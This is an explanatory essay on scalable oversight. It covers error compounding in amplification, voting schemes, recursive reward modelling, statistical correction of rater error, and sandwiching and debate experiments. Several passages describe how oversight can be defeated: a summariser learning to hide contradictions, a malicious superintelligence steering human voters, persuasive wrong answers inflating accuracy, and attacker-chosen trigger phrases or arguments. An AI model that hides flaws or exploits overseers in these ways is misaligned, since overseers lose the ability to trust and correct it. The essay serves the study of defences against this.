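Suppose a person works with ten assistants, each assistant fails 1% of the time, and one failure is enough to spoil the result. If the failures are independent, the team fails with probability

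1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

A new model then learns to imitate the team, and ten copies of that model form the next team. If each new model fails as often as the team it imitates, the failure rate is 63% after two rounds and above 99.9% after three. Starting with more reliable assistants only delays this growth, and even an initial failure rate of one in a billion tasks reaches 63% after nine rounds.

This calculation can overstate the danger. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the formula gives only an upper bound when later agents in a chain may correct earlier mistakes. An assistant can also pass on only its answer, without its reasoning. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) notes that this keeps mistakes in the reasoning away from other parts of the task, though a wrong answer still gets through. If all ten assistants failed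 on exactly the same occasions, the team would fail only 1% of the time, but a vote among them would not correct any errors.

### Voting between rounds

In 2016, Christiano coined the term "reliability amplification" for the problem of combining copies of a usually reliable assistant into a group that fails less often. In his scheme, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

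If each copy fails independently with probability ε, at least two of the three fail with probability

3ε² − 2ε³

For ε = 1%, this is about 0.03%, but only if two good copies outvote a bad one every time. About 3ε of the groups contain a bad copy. If the other two copies cannot tell its proposal from a good one, it wins a third of the time, and the failure rate is still about ε, the same as for a single copy.

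Even with perfect recognition, the vote helps overall only if it removes more errors than combining assistants adds. Combining ten assistants multiplies a small failure rate, ε, by about ten. A vote among three such teams reduces the failure rate from 10ε to about 3(10ε)², or 300ε², which is lower than ε only if ε is below about 1 in 300. The exact threshold is slightly higher, at about 0.35%.

| Failure rate of one assistant | Team of ten | Vote among three teams |
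|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| 3% | 26% | 17% |

Further rounds widen the gap. A second round takes the 0.1% assistants to about 0.003% and the 1% assistants to about 13%.

The assistants with a 1% error rate would do better if they voted on each sub-question before combining their work. Answering each of ten sub-questions three times takes 30 answers, the same as using three teams of ten. Voting first cuts the error rate on each sub-question from 1% to 0.03%, and combining the ten results raises it only to 0.3%. With this order, the first round reduces the error rate if it starts below about 1 in 30.

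Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to the smallest possible steps. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. They asked a small language model for one move at a time and sampled answers until one led by three votes. The system finished without a mistake. If an answer is right with probability p and has one rival, it gains a lead of k votes first with probability

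1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per move, taking a single answer per move would almost never complete the puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. But the researchers supplied the strategy in advance, and each move had one right answer that a computer could match exactly, while a team that has to plan its own research has neither advantage.

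Voting also takes time that assistants could spend on the problem, which makes the group less capable. If teamwork multiplies errors by ten and a vote divides them by four, each round needs two votes. The scheme then works only if teamwork adds more ability than two votes take away.

### When the vote can also go wrong

People seldom give identical answers in words, so someone has to decide which answers agree, and that person can make mistakes too. John von Neumann studied a similar problem in 1952, when he asked how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. His circuits used majority gates, components that take three inputs and output whichever value is more common. Each gate reverses its own output with probability ε. If each input is independently wrong with probability a, the output is wrong with probability

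ε + (1 − 2ε)(3a² − 2a³)

Suppose the gate's own error rate, ε, is 1% and the inputs are wrong 10% of the time. One level of voting reduces the error to 3.7% and a second to 1.4%, but further levels never bring it below ε. If ε is one sixth or more, voting makes the output less reliable than the inputs.

Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates*, describe how close designers can get to that limit. Von Neumann's construction alternated levels that compute with levels that correct errors, and he showed that it works for ε below 0.73%. In 1991, Hajek and Weller proved that one sixth is the exact limit for tree-shaped circuits with three-input gates. Evans and Schulman extended this to gates with any odd number k of inputs, for which the limit is

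½ − 2ᵏ⁻² / (k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2))

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The limit rises to 23.3% for five inputs and 27.1% for seven. "Reliable" in these theorems means only that the error stays below some fixed number less than one half.

The figure of 1 in 300 therefore applies to one design for amplification, in which errors grow tenfold between votes, and is not a fundamental limit. The limit of one sixth applies to the noise in each component of the best possible tree-shaped design. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) presents a proof that a gate with error rate ε passes on at most (1 − 2ε)² of the information about an input. At ε = 10%, that is 64% for one gate and about 1% for a chain of ten. To stay reliable with noisier gates, a circuit needs many parallel routes for the same information, and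 a human team would need correspondingly more people.

Combining assistants works much better when they abstain than when they give wrong answers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses agents that either answer correctly or abstain. If three such assistants each independently abstain 10% of the time, at least one answers correctly 99.9% of the time. If they instead gave wrong answers 10% of the time, a majority vote would be wrong 2.8% of the time.

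Some checks also provide more information when they pass than when they fail. In an example from Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, a four-step proof has an error in the third step. If a group of steps passes a test, the result shows that they are all sound, but a failed test identifies the bad step only if the others are already known to be sound. Their theory does not cover confidently wrong answers, which are the main concern in oversight.

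### What voting requires

Voting relies on copies failing independently, and copies of one model may not. Meyerson and colleagues ran their chosen model twice on 10,000 random moves of the Hanoi puzzle, and it got no move wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, it had repeated trouble with a few moves, one of which needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding very long or badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong. Mistaken human judgements may have no such warning signs.

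Sound copies must also be able to agree on a correct answer. Christiano gave the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks at random. If copies with different good answers cannot recognise each other's answers as good, the bad answer looks no different from the rest, and voting cannot reduce the error rate below 1%.

Agreement is harder to reach when a task takes many steps. Suppose three planners each have a different strategy and vote for the best first move. The vote commits the group to one planner's strategy, and if that planner fails later, the other two may not know how to continue. To avoid this, all three would have to write a shared plan that any of them could carry out.

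The third requirement is that the copies have roughly equal abilities. In a group of two people and one malicious superintelligence, the people hold a majority and can reject the superintelligence's own proposal, but it can still steer them towards whichever of their two proposals has a flaw they cannot see. About 3ε of the groups contain a bad copy, so a vote could triple the failure rate if that copy always got its way.

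### Questions that fool every copy

Christiano assumed that each copy is good or bad at random, and that a good copy behaves well on every input. One reader objected that an assistant might be very likely to fail on particular questions. On questions that most copies get wrong, voting makes a wrong answer more likely, as it does with people.

A simple accuracy test may not distinguish independent errors from errors that every copy of an assistant shares. If every copy fails on the same 1% of questions, a team that needs ten unrelated answers fails 9.6% of the time, however many copies vote.

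In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano illustrates the difference with imaginary copies of himself. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance each day of feeling an irresistible urge to cause destruction, a large group would rarely have more than one destructive member on the same day. But a clever argument that persuaded one copy to sabotage the group's work would persuade every other copy who heard it.

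### Breaking bad inputs into pieces

Christiano proposed security amplification to make inputs that cause failure harder to find, even if the developer doesn't know in advance what they are. In his proposed method, meta-execution, no one sees the whole input. Each person sees a short message that refers to other parts of the input by labels, and can ask other people about those parts. An attacker who controls the input therefore has only indirect control over what each person reads.

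His simplest example is a magic phrase, such as "not playing solitaire", that makes a person fail whenever they read it. Under meta-execution, the person receives only a reference to a list of words, and a different person handles each word, so the group might work out what the sentence means without anyone reading it in full. An attacker would have to engineer a situation in which one member happens to write the phrase to another, and members can make this harder by varying their wording at random. The method cannot help if the trigger is as common as "one more".

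A rare phrase could still appear by accident in a long computation. But it would cause an occasional random failure instead of a reliable one, and voting can deal with random failures. Security amplification is thus meant to turn some systematic errors into noise.

Splitting up words does not protect against an unreasonably compelling argument, which convinces people although it should not, because someone eventually has to judge whether the conclusion follows. Christiano suggested asking this more abstractly, for example whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], with different people examining each part. A person could then review the record of that evaluation and ask whether it should have convinced anyone. However, an attacker might find an argument that still seems convincing in the review, in a review of the review, and so on, in which case no number of rounds would remove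 the weakness. Christiano found it hard to construct a plausible example and was unsure whether such an argument would deserve to be called unreasonable.

Mistaken intuitions are the hardest case for this approach. People can answer some questions in twenty seconds but cannot explain their answers or divide the questions further. Most of these intuitions may be sound while a few are badly wrong. Christiano hoped that changing the surrounding argument would expose the bad ones, but this depends on people answering other questions correctly. If lawyers share a mistaken intuition about what clause 14 means, they will still rely on it after dividing the contract into smaller pieces.

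Christiano later added a note that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own. One objection raised in discussion of the method was that a system flexible enough to answer general questions can probably carry out any computation, including a harmful one assembled from harmless-looking pieces. Computer attackers already do this when they chain together fragments of a legitimate program to make it run their own instructions. Another objection was that a bureaucracy of well-behaved members does not necessarily behave well as a whole.

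### Errors passed up through reward models

In recursive reward modelling, mistakes spread through the ratings that assistants help the user give. In the novel-writing example, suppose the user prefers tidy plot summaries and doesn't notice when they leave out contradictions. A reward model learns this preference, and the summarising assistant learns to omit contradictions. The user then relies on the summaries to rate novels and gives full marks to inconsistent plots. A second reward model learns from those ratings, so the novelist isn't rewarded for keeping its plots consistent.

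Occasional random omissions would do less harm. Inconsistent novels would still get lower ratings on average, and the second reward model could learn from the difference. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, an overseer who fails at random 1% of the time changes the average reward by at most 0.01, so most of the gap in average reward between good and terrible behaviour remains.

Leike and colleagues left it open whether small mistakes lead to larger ones further up the hierarchy or whether training can dampen them. A simple model, which is not theirs, shows what this depends on. Suppose each level adds an error b of its own and passes on a multiple g of the error below it:

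eₖ = b + g × eₖ₋₁

With b = 2% and no error below the first level, the error at the fifth level is 3.9% if g is 0.5, 10% if g is 1, and 26% if g is 1.5. When g is below 1, the error never exceeds b/(1 − g), however many levels there are. Leike and colleagues compare the guarantee they hope for to a proof by induction, in which each well-trained agent makes it possible to train the next one well. That argument works only if the error stays below some limit as levels are added. Nobody has measured g for a realistic hierarchy, and it could change from one level to the next.

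The user also becomes less able to notice problems as the hierarchy grows, because assistants do more of the evaluation. For example, a user who sees only summaries of a novel cannot discover plot inconsistencies that they could find by reading the book.

### When judging is easier than doing

Recursive reward modelling relies on evaluation being easier than production for many tasks. Leike and colleagues support this with an example from computer science. Finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start can take a very long time, but checking a proposed route is quick.

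Checking a proposal takes less work than producing one, but that doesn't make the check accurate. Unlike a route checker, a human evaluator can make mistakes. If the evaluator would wrongly accept even one bad proposal in a million, an agent that searches for high ratings may find it.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating an answer is not always easier than producing it. If the agent only answers yes or no, judging the answer takes as much knowledge as giving it. They expect evaluation to be easier when the user also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is usually easier than producing one. But an explanation helps only if people can find its flaws, and the debates over physics questions showed that an argument can be false even when no one can find the mistake.

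Adding levels makes each step in ability smaller but gives the hierarchy more places to fail. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models a chain in which each trusted system oversees a stronger one, and calculates the number of levels most likely to succeed. The strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer on a general ability scale modelled on chess ratings. With the best number of levels, the projected success rate was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about finding hidden backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower for stronger systems. Because these figures are projections from games, they show how quickly failures can add up but do not predict the success of a particular hierarchy of reward models.

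### Fixes for recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues suggest using ensembles, groups of agents or models whose combined judgement may be more reliable than any single one. Ensembles can average out differences between models that learned different things from the same ratings, but they cannot restore information that the ratings never contained. If every summary omitted the contradictions, ten reward models trained on the resulting ratings would all miss them. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not remove it.

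Uncertainty estimates could show when an agent should ask the user or act cautiously. They are most useful for unfamiliar inputs. If a reward model is trained on thousands of consistent but mistaken ratings, its estimated uncertainty about them will probably be low.

An agent can also search for weaknesses in a reward model. Leike and colleagues propose training agents to do this, so that the user can review the failures they find and add them to the training data. This helps with errors that the user recognises once they see an example. A user who knew that the summariser hid contradictions could start penalising it for doing so.

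Dividing up the evaluation also creates a risk that nobody assesses some aspect of the work, which the agent may then change in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and a second agent point out what the proposal leaves out. For the novel, the second agent might notice that nobody was checking the plot for consistency. This works only if the second agent hasn't overlooked the same thing and the user accepts its criticism.

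Their other suggestion is to judge a proposed division by its real-world results. If readers complained about contradictions in published novels, the user would learn of a fault missing from every summary. Such evidence is valuable because it comes from outside the hierarchy. The 2026 survey similarly concludes that when models judge their own work, errors can build up until the judge marks every answer correct, so the evaluation needs evidence independent of both the model and its judge. However, real-world results may come too late to guide training, as with economic policy.

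Leike and colleagues also recommend gathering feedback while the agent trains, instead of relying on a finished reward model. The user can then correct loopholes as the agent discovers them. They also suggest training all the agents together, so that assistants practise on the kind of work they will have to assess.

### Which errors repetition removes

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove a theorem about multi-step tasks. At each step, a model proposes k possible actions. Critics reject some of them, and a judge compares the rest in pairs. An action is good if it keeps a correct solution possible and brings it closer. The step succeeds if the proposals include a good action and the system selects one.

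Their bound on the chance of failing the whole task is

L × (B + Rₖ + k² (1 − β)ᵐ e^(−2rσ²))

L is the largest number of steps the task can take. B is the chance of a blind spot, a situation in which the model never proposes a good action, and Rₖ is the chance that a good action was possible but did not appear in k attempts. The last term covers selection mistakes. Each of m critics rejects a bad action with probability at least β, and each of r comparisons favours a good action over a bad one with probability at least ½ + σ.

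Suppose a task has ten steps and B is zero. The model makes 20 proposals per step, each good with probability 30%, so all 20 are bad 0.08% of the time. Ten critics examine each proposal and catch a bad one half the time. The judge picks the better of two actions only 60% of the time, but makes 251 comparisons of each pair. The selection term is then about 0.26%, and the chance of failing the whole task is at most 3.4%. Judging every pair could take as many as 47,690 comparisons at a single step, although the critics would usually remove most of the bad actions first.

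If the model has a 1% chance of a blind spot at each step, the bound rises to 13.4%. More proposals and comparisons can reduce the other terms, but only a different source of proposals can remove the 10 percentage points that come from blind spots.

The theorem requires repeated judgements of the same actions to be independent, but errors at different steps need not be, as long as the failure rate stays low at every step the system reaches. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that having many good proposals does not help a system recognise them. Their proof uses a set of actions of which all but one are good, much like Christiano's example of 99 good answers and one bad one. Without some information about which action is bad, drawing more samples does not help the system identify it.

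Their experiments measured the two requirements separately, mostly for the choice of a final answer. On 500 software problems, a single attempt by the language model GPT-5.4 nano succeeded 67.0% of the time. With eight attempts per problem, at least one was correct on 79.0% of the problems, and the selection system solved 76.4%. For 89% of the problems the system failed to solve, all eight attempts were wrong. Doubling the attempts to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one correct attempt only to 79.2%.

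Better information improved selection even when the proposals stayed the same. With another model, giving the judge access to the software's full code raised its advantage over chance from 4 to 9 percentage points, and the share of problems solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. This suggests that, in human oversight, showing a judge relevant new evidence can help more than asking the judge again.

The theorem requires the judge to favour the good action in every pair of a good and a bad one, so it does not cover a consistent human bias. If reviewers usually prefer polished but flawed research plans to sound ones, more comparisons make the wrong choice more certain. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found a milder version of this with AI judges. When a judge's preferences ran against correctness, using it to select answers gave worse results than not selecting at all.

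## Measurements of human error

Repeated judgements help only if raters tend towards the right answer, so an overseer needs to know how noisy and how biased the raters are. Noise is fairly easy to measure, because the overseer can ask people the same question again and count how often their answers change. Measuring bias also requires knowing the right answer, or something close to it, and scalable oversight deals with work whose right answers are hard to find. Every measurement of bias therefore depends on a substitute for the right answer, such as a consensus or an expert's verdict.

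### Splitting up disagreement

Survey researchers and psychologists have long split the errors in people's answers into parts with different causes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply this approach to people who label data for AI. They treat the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t as a sum of four terms:

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true value, βⱼ is an error the item tends to cause in everyone, ρᵢ is the annotator's steady tendency, and σᵢⱼₜ is a residual that covers passing causes such as fatigue. A sentence like "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" causes item error because readers cannot tell whether the bird or the cage talks. For categories such as right and wrong, the model adds the terms on a log-odds scale and converts the sum into probabilities.

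The researchers tried this on VariErr, a set of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence of each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and explained their choices. Two months later, the same four judged which labels and explanations made sense.

Chew and colleagues first counted the label with the most approvals as correct. By this standard, a typical annotator mislabelled a typical item about 18% of the time. The rate rose to 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only to 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone. They then rescored the same labels, counting an error when annotators later rejected their own explanation. By this second standard, the item made almost no difference, but the error rate rose from 7% for a typical annotator to 21% for one who was one standard deviation more error-prone.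 Whether an overseer rewrote the confusing items or retrained the annotators would therefore depend on which analysis they saw.

In a third analysis, Chew and colleagues examined who approved whose labels. Some annotators were much stricter than others, and certain pairs agreed more than their general strictness would predict. The researchers take this as a sign that people interpret the sentences in different but consistent ways, though they acknowledge that two people might also agree because they share a bad habit. The 16 pairings include each annotator judging their own labels, which may explain part of the pattern. With only four annotators, all estimates of differences between people are rough.

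The study provides little evidence about momentary lapses because nobody labelled the same item twice. The two "occasions" in the model are a single label scored with and without its explanation.

This kind of analysis also cannot detect an error that all the annotators share. The labels depend only on the sum of an item's true value, μⱼ, and the error everyone makes about it, βⱼ, so no number of labels can separate the two. If all four annotators accept the same faulty inference, it becomes the consensus, and the analysis counts all four labels as correct and the item as easy.

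### How imperfect raters distort a measured accuracy

Suppose raters accept or reject an AI system's answers, and the overseer takes the share they accept as the system's accuracy. Let θ be the true accuracy, s the rate at which raters accept right answers, and a the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Right answers make up θ of the total and wrong ones 1 − θ, so the measured accuracy is

r = s·θ + a·(1 − θ)

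With θ = 0.9, s = 0.95 and a = 0.2, r is 0.855 + 0.02, or 0.875. Rejecting right answers lowers the measured accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and accepting wrong answers raises it by 2, so the measurement is 2.5 points too low. The same raters would measure a system with a true accuracy of 50% at 57.5%. Their two kinds of mistake cancel only at a true accuracy of 80%. They also understate differences between systems, since they would measure an improvement from 90% to 95% as 3.75 points.

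Collecting more ratings makes r more precise but does not move it towards θ, so with enough ratings the overseer becomes nearly certain of the wrong figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 85.4% to 89.6% after 1,000 independent ratings, and from about 87.3% to 87.7% after 100,000.

An overseer who knows s and a can reverse the distortion:

θ = (r − a) / (s − a) = (0.875 − 0.2) / (0.95 − 0.2) = 0.9

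*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives these formulas for human raters. Rogan and Gladen used the same approach in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction fails if s equals a, because raters then accept right and wrong answers equally often and their verdicts carry no information about accuracy.

If the overseer does not know s and a, a measured accuracy of 87.5% is compatible with many true values. The true accuracy could be 87.5% if the raters are perfect, or 75% if they accept every right answer and half the wrong ones. Even a modest mistake about the raters can distort the corrected accuracy. If the overseer believes that s is 0.90 when it is 0.95, the corrected accuracy is 96.4% instead of 90%.

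The rates the overseer measured must also still hold when the overseer uses them. Suppose a new version of the system is right only 80% of the time, but its wrong answers are so convincing that raters accept 60% of them. Measured accuracy is then 76% + 12%, or 88%, slightly higher than before.

To estimate s and a, the overseer needs answers that experts have marked right or wrong. If experts check 1,000 random answers from the 90% accurate system, they will find about 900 right and 100 wrong. By Choi and colleagues' approximation, the uncertainty in s and a then leaves a standard error of about 1.02 points in the corrected accuracy, however many ordinary ratings the overseer collects. The share of the 1,000 answers that the experts accept estimates θ directly, with a standard error of 0.95 points. The correction is therefore worthwhile mainly when s and a are stable enough to reuse for many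 measurements.

Choi and colleagues ran their experiments on multiple-choice questions with known answers, using AI models rather than human raters as the imperfect judges. Even in an idealised calculation, correcting a judge's verdicts needed fewer human labels than checking answers directly in only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge and a tested model on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. If the human labels used for calibration are themselves wrong, s and a measure how well the judge agrees with people rather than how well it recognises right answers.

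### Expert review of a random subset

Expert checks give a more precise estimate when the overseer combines them with the ordinary ratings of the same answers. Of the 1,000 answers in the example, the experts would accept about 4.5% that raters had rejected and reject about 2% that raters had accepted. The overseer adds the difference of 2.5 points to the 87.5% measured across all the answers and gets 90%. If the raters have judged a very large number of answers, the standard error is about 0.80 points, 15% less than with the expert verdicts alone. The gain is modest because the raters disagree with the experts on 6.5% of answers, which makes the size of the correction uncertain.

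Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, develop a method of this kind with three layers. A computer scores every item, two people label a random sample, and an expert settles the label for a random part of that sample. Each item then gets a corrected value:

g + (m − g)/π₁ + (A − m)/(π₁π₂)

Here A is the expert's label, g is a prediction of A from the computer's score and other facts about the item, and m is a prediction of A that also uses the human labels. The second term applies only to items that people labelled, and the third only to items that an expert reviewed. π₁ is the chance that people label an item, and π₂ is the chance that an expert then reviews it. With π₁ = 10% and π₂ = 25%, each expert correction counts 40 times because it stands for 40 items. Individual corrected values may not make sense as labels, but their average is right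 even if both predictions are poor.

Chew and Williams used these values to estimate how strongly a label depends on another property of the item. In simulations with 50,000 items, their method reduced the typical error (root mean square error) by 17% in an easy scenario and 10% in a more realistic one, compared with using the expert labels alone. With unreliable raters, a weak computer score and few expert labels, the reduction was only about 1%. On 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which people had labelled for personal attacks, the reduction was about 15%. The "expert" labels in that test came from a separate panel of crowdworkers, so the experiment shows that the sampling method works on real disagreement, but it does not show that experts judge correctly.

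Majority votes did much worse than expert review at the same task. In the simulations, both raters tended to fail on the same hard items, and none of the 95% confidence intervals based on a majority vote contained the true strength of the relationship. The vote still estimated the overall share of positive labels to within one percentage point on average, because mistakes in opposite directions nearly cancelled. An overseer could therefore measure a system's accuracy well and still badly misjudge which kinds of answer are most likely to fail.

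Chew and Williams suggest sending experts mainly the items on which raters disagree. In their simulations, the method's advantage over using the expert labels alone was somewhat larger with this selection than when every item had the same chance of review. But every item in the sample must have some chance of review, or experts will never see the items on which both raters make the same mistake. The overseer must also record each item's chance of selection, since the correction depends on it.

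The method treats the expert's labels as correct. To test the effect of expert errors, Chew and Williams simulated experts who mislabeled 7.5% of one kind of item and 2.5% of the rest. The estimated relationship was about 13% too weak, and the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value fell from 94% to 78%.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions span so many fields that no single expert can answer them. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but still know that it is not a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial knowledge.

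Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The overseer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the right answer is the one in their field. A yes settles the question. A no rules out one answer, and the overseer checks whether the AI system chose it. A system that is right never chooses a ruled-out answer. A system that is wrong chooses it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong answers. If q is the share of these questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out answer, and A is now the system's accuracy, then

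1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), so A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 95% of the time is right 85% of the time.

A ruled-out answer carries less information than a full one, so the overseer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A ruled-out answers to match the precision of one full answer, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is about 3.4 with four options and 85% accuracy, and 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

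Yin and colleagues found the same pattern. On a set of medical exam questions, they used 300 ruled-out answers to estimate the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5-nano at 92.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The full set of right answers gave the same accuracy. When models had to assign Japanese financial reports to 16 industries, the standard deviation was 16.5 points, even with 15 ruled-out answers for every full answer in the comparison. Combining both kinds of answer usually gave the most precise estimates. The researchers also used ruled-out answers to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the agents it found outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

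The researchers simulated the specialists in these experiments by generating every "no" from the known right answers, so the specialists never made mistakes. Mistakes by real specialists would greatly affect the estimated accuracy, because the formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1. If mistakes lower q by one percentage point, the estimated accuracy falls by three points with four options and by 15 points with 16.

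The method also assumes that each question has exactly one right answer, which is on the list and falls within one specialist's field. The choice of specialist must also be random, so a question about chest pain must sometimes go to a dermatologist. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can take this form. For example, when a large software service fails, the engineers responsible for each component can report that the fault is not in theirs.

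### Confidence, discussion and time

Overseers can also try to get better judgements from their existing raters. AISI proposes weighting judgements by confidence, which could apply to individual choices that a rater was unsure about, or to raters whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. Much of the evidence on confidence comes from perception experiments, in which the experimenter always knows the right answer. AISI also asks whether raters would do better if they discussed their answers or took more time.

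In 2010, Bahrami and colleagues had pairs of people look for a faint visual target and discuss any disagreement. Pairs of similar ability did better together than the better partner did alone, while pairs of very different ability did worse. *Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a simple rule could replace the discussion. Twenty-nine pairs of men saw two brief displays, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each man privately chose the display he thought contained the patch and marked his confidence on a five-step scale. When the two disagreed, one of them made a joint decision after seeing both marks. About half the pairs could also talk.

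The researchers then calculated how each pair would have done by always following the more confident partner. This rule beat the better partner when the weaker one was at least about 60% as sensitive to the contrast, and did worse when the gap was larger. The pairs' own decisions were about as good as the rule's when the partners were similar, and better when the weaker partner was less than about 80% as sensitive, perhaps partly because pairs tended to side with the partner whose confidence better predicted his accuracy. Letting partners talk made no significant difference once they could see the confidence marks.

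In oversight, weighting feedback by raters' confidence may be risky when raters differ widely in skill. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes that the same stated confidence can also reflect very different degrees of doubt in different people. Putting everyone's confidence ratings on a common scale can make matters worse. When Bang and colleagues did this, it slightly helped pairs with similar skill but slightly hurt pairs with different skill, probably because it removed real differences in skill along with differences in how people use the scale.

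The experiment is mainly evidence about noise. Each man's perception varied from moment to moment, and his partner could often make up for his lapses. If an optical illusion had misled both men, the more confident one would have been just as wrong as the other. The pairs also received feedback during the experiment, which may have helped them learn whose confidence to trust. Raters of advanced AI work might never find out who was right.

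AISI cites a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues as evidence that discussion can improve a group's accuracy far more than one might expect. But people who have persuaded one another no longer give independent answers, a problem that confidence weighting avoids. An overseer can limit this problem by collecting private answers before the discussion, as Bang and colleagues did, so that the two sets can be compared.

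Rater time can be used for longer reflection or for collecting more answers. Suppose a rater is right 70% of the time after one minute and 75% after three. A majority vote of three people who each take one minute would be right 78% of the time, so collecting more answers is the better use of three minutes. On a question that misleads people, where a quick answer is right only 30% of the time, the same vote would be right 22% of the time, and reflection is better if it helps at all. AISI cites work by Masis and colleagues (2023) which holds that people should ideally decide quickly on both very easy and very hard questions. Extra time is most useful for questions in between, but AISI lists as an open question whether raters of AI work can tell which questions those are.

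Outside perception experiments, it may be unclear what counts as the right answer. AISI assumes that the quality of an AI system's work is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it right away. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) defines the right answer, including for questions about values, as the one a person would give after having their biases pointed out, with all the world's knowledge at hand and unlimited time to think. No experiment can collect such answers, and Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to persist even under those conditions.

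## Experiments with human judges

Researchers can test oversight by choosing questions whose answers experts know and the participants do not. In a design called sandwiching, the AI system is more capable than the participants but less capable than the experts. Participants use the unreliable system to look for the right answers. The researchers then compare the participants' answers with the experts', which can reveal even a mistake that every participant makes.

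### Early results

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* describes a sandwiching experiment with ten people. Five answered four-option exam questions from MMLU, a widely used test of AI systems. The other five answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant that often made mistakes, and then another 100 without it.

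| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the assistant did better than people alone or the assistant alone. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores, but the choice of 100 questions alone could move each human score by up to about ten percentage points. The researchers left out one person from each group, each of whom had done better without help than the assistant did. Unlike real overseers, participants saw the right answer after each question.

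On 84 of the exam questions, the combined vote of the four remaining participants had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but was right only 81% of the time. Some participants had accepted false claims from the assistant because the claims sounded plausible.

Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that single-turn debate, in which people read one argument for each side, did not help them answer hard reading-comprehension questions. But Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) both found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, human judges reached up to 88% accuracy on reading comprehension. Judges also agreed more often with stronger consultants, and they became less accurate because the consultants were often arguing for the wrong answer. Jain and colleagues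 conclude from this work that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not.

### Why deference is the baseline to beat

In these consultancy experiments, the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always accepts its answer is right only 50% of the time. This lets researchers study good and bad advice equally, but it makes consultancy easy to beat. In practice, a developer would usually oversee a model that is right much more often. If the model is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time. A protocol that raises a judge's accuracy from 60% to 80% could therefore beat consultancy and still give worse answers than accepting everything that model says.

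Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing oversight protocols against open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it considers correct. They knew of no public test with human judges in which an oversight protocol had outperformed open consultancy with a frontier model.

A judge who accepts every answer can score well but provides no oversight, because they never catch a mistake. Training on that judge's approval would reward right and wrong answers alike. A useful test therefore measures how often judges are right when the model is wrong, as well as their overall accuracy.

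Recchia and colleagues suspected that partial deference had contributed to the success on exam questions in 2022, with people answering the questions they knew and accepting the assistant's answer on the rest. They reanalysed the conversations and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before answering correctly and 5.6 before answering incorrectly (p = 0.013). Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

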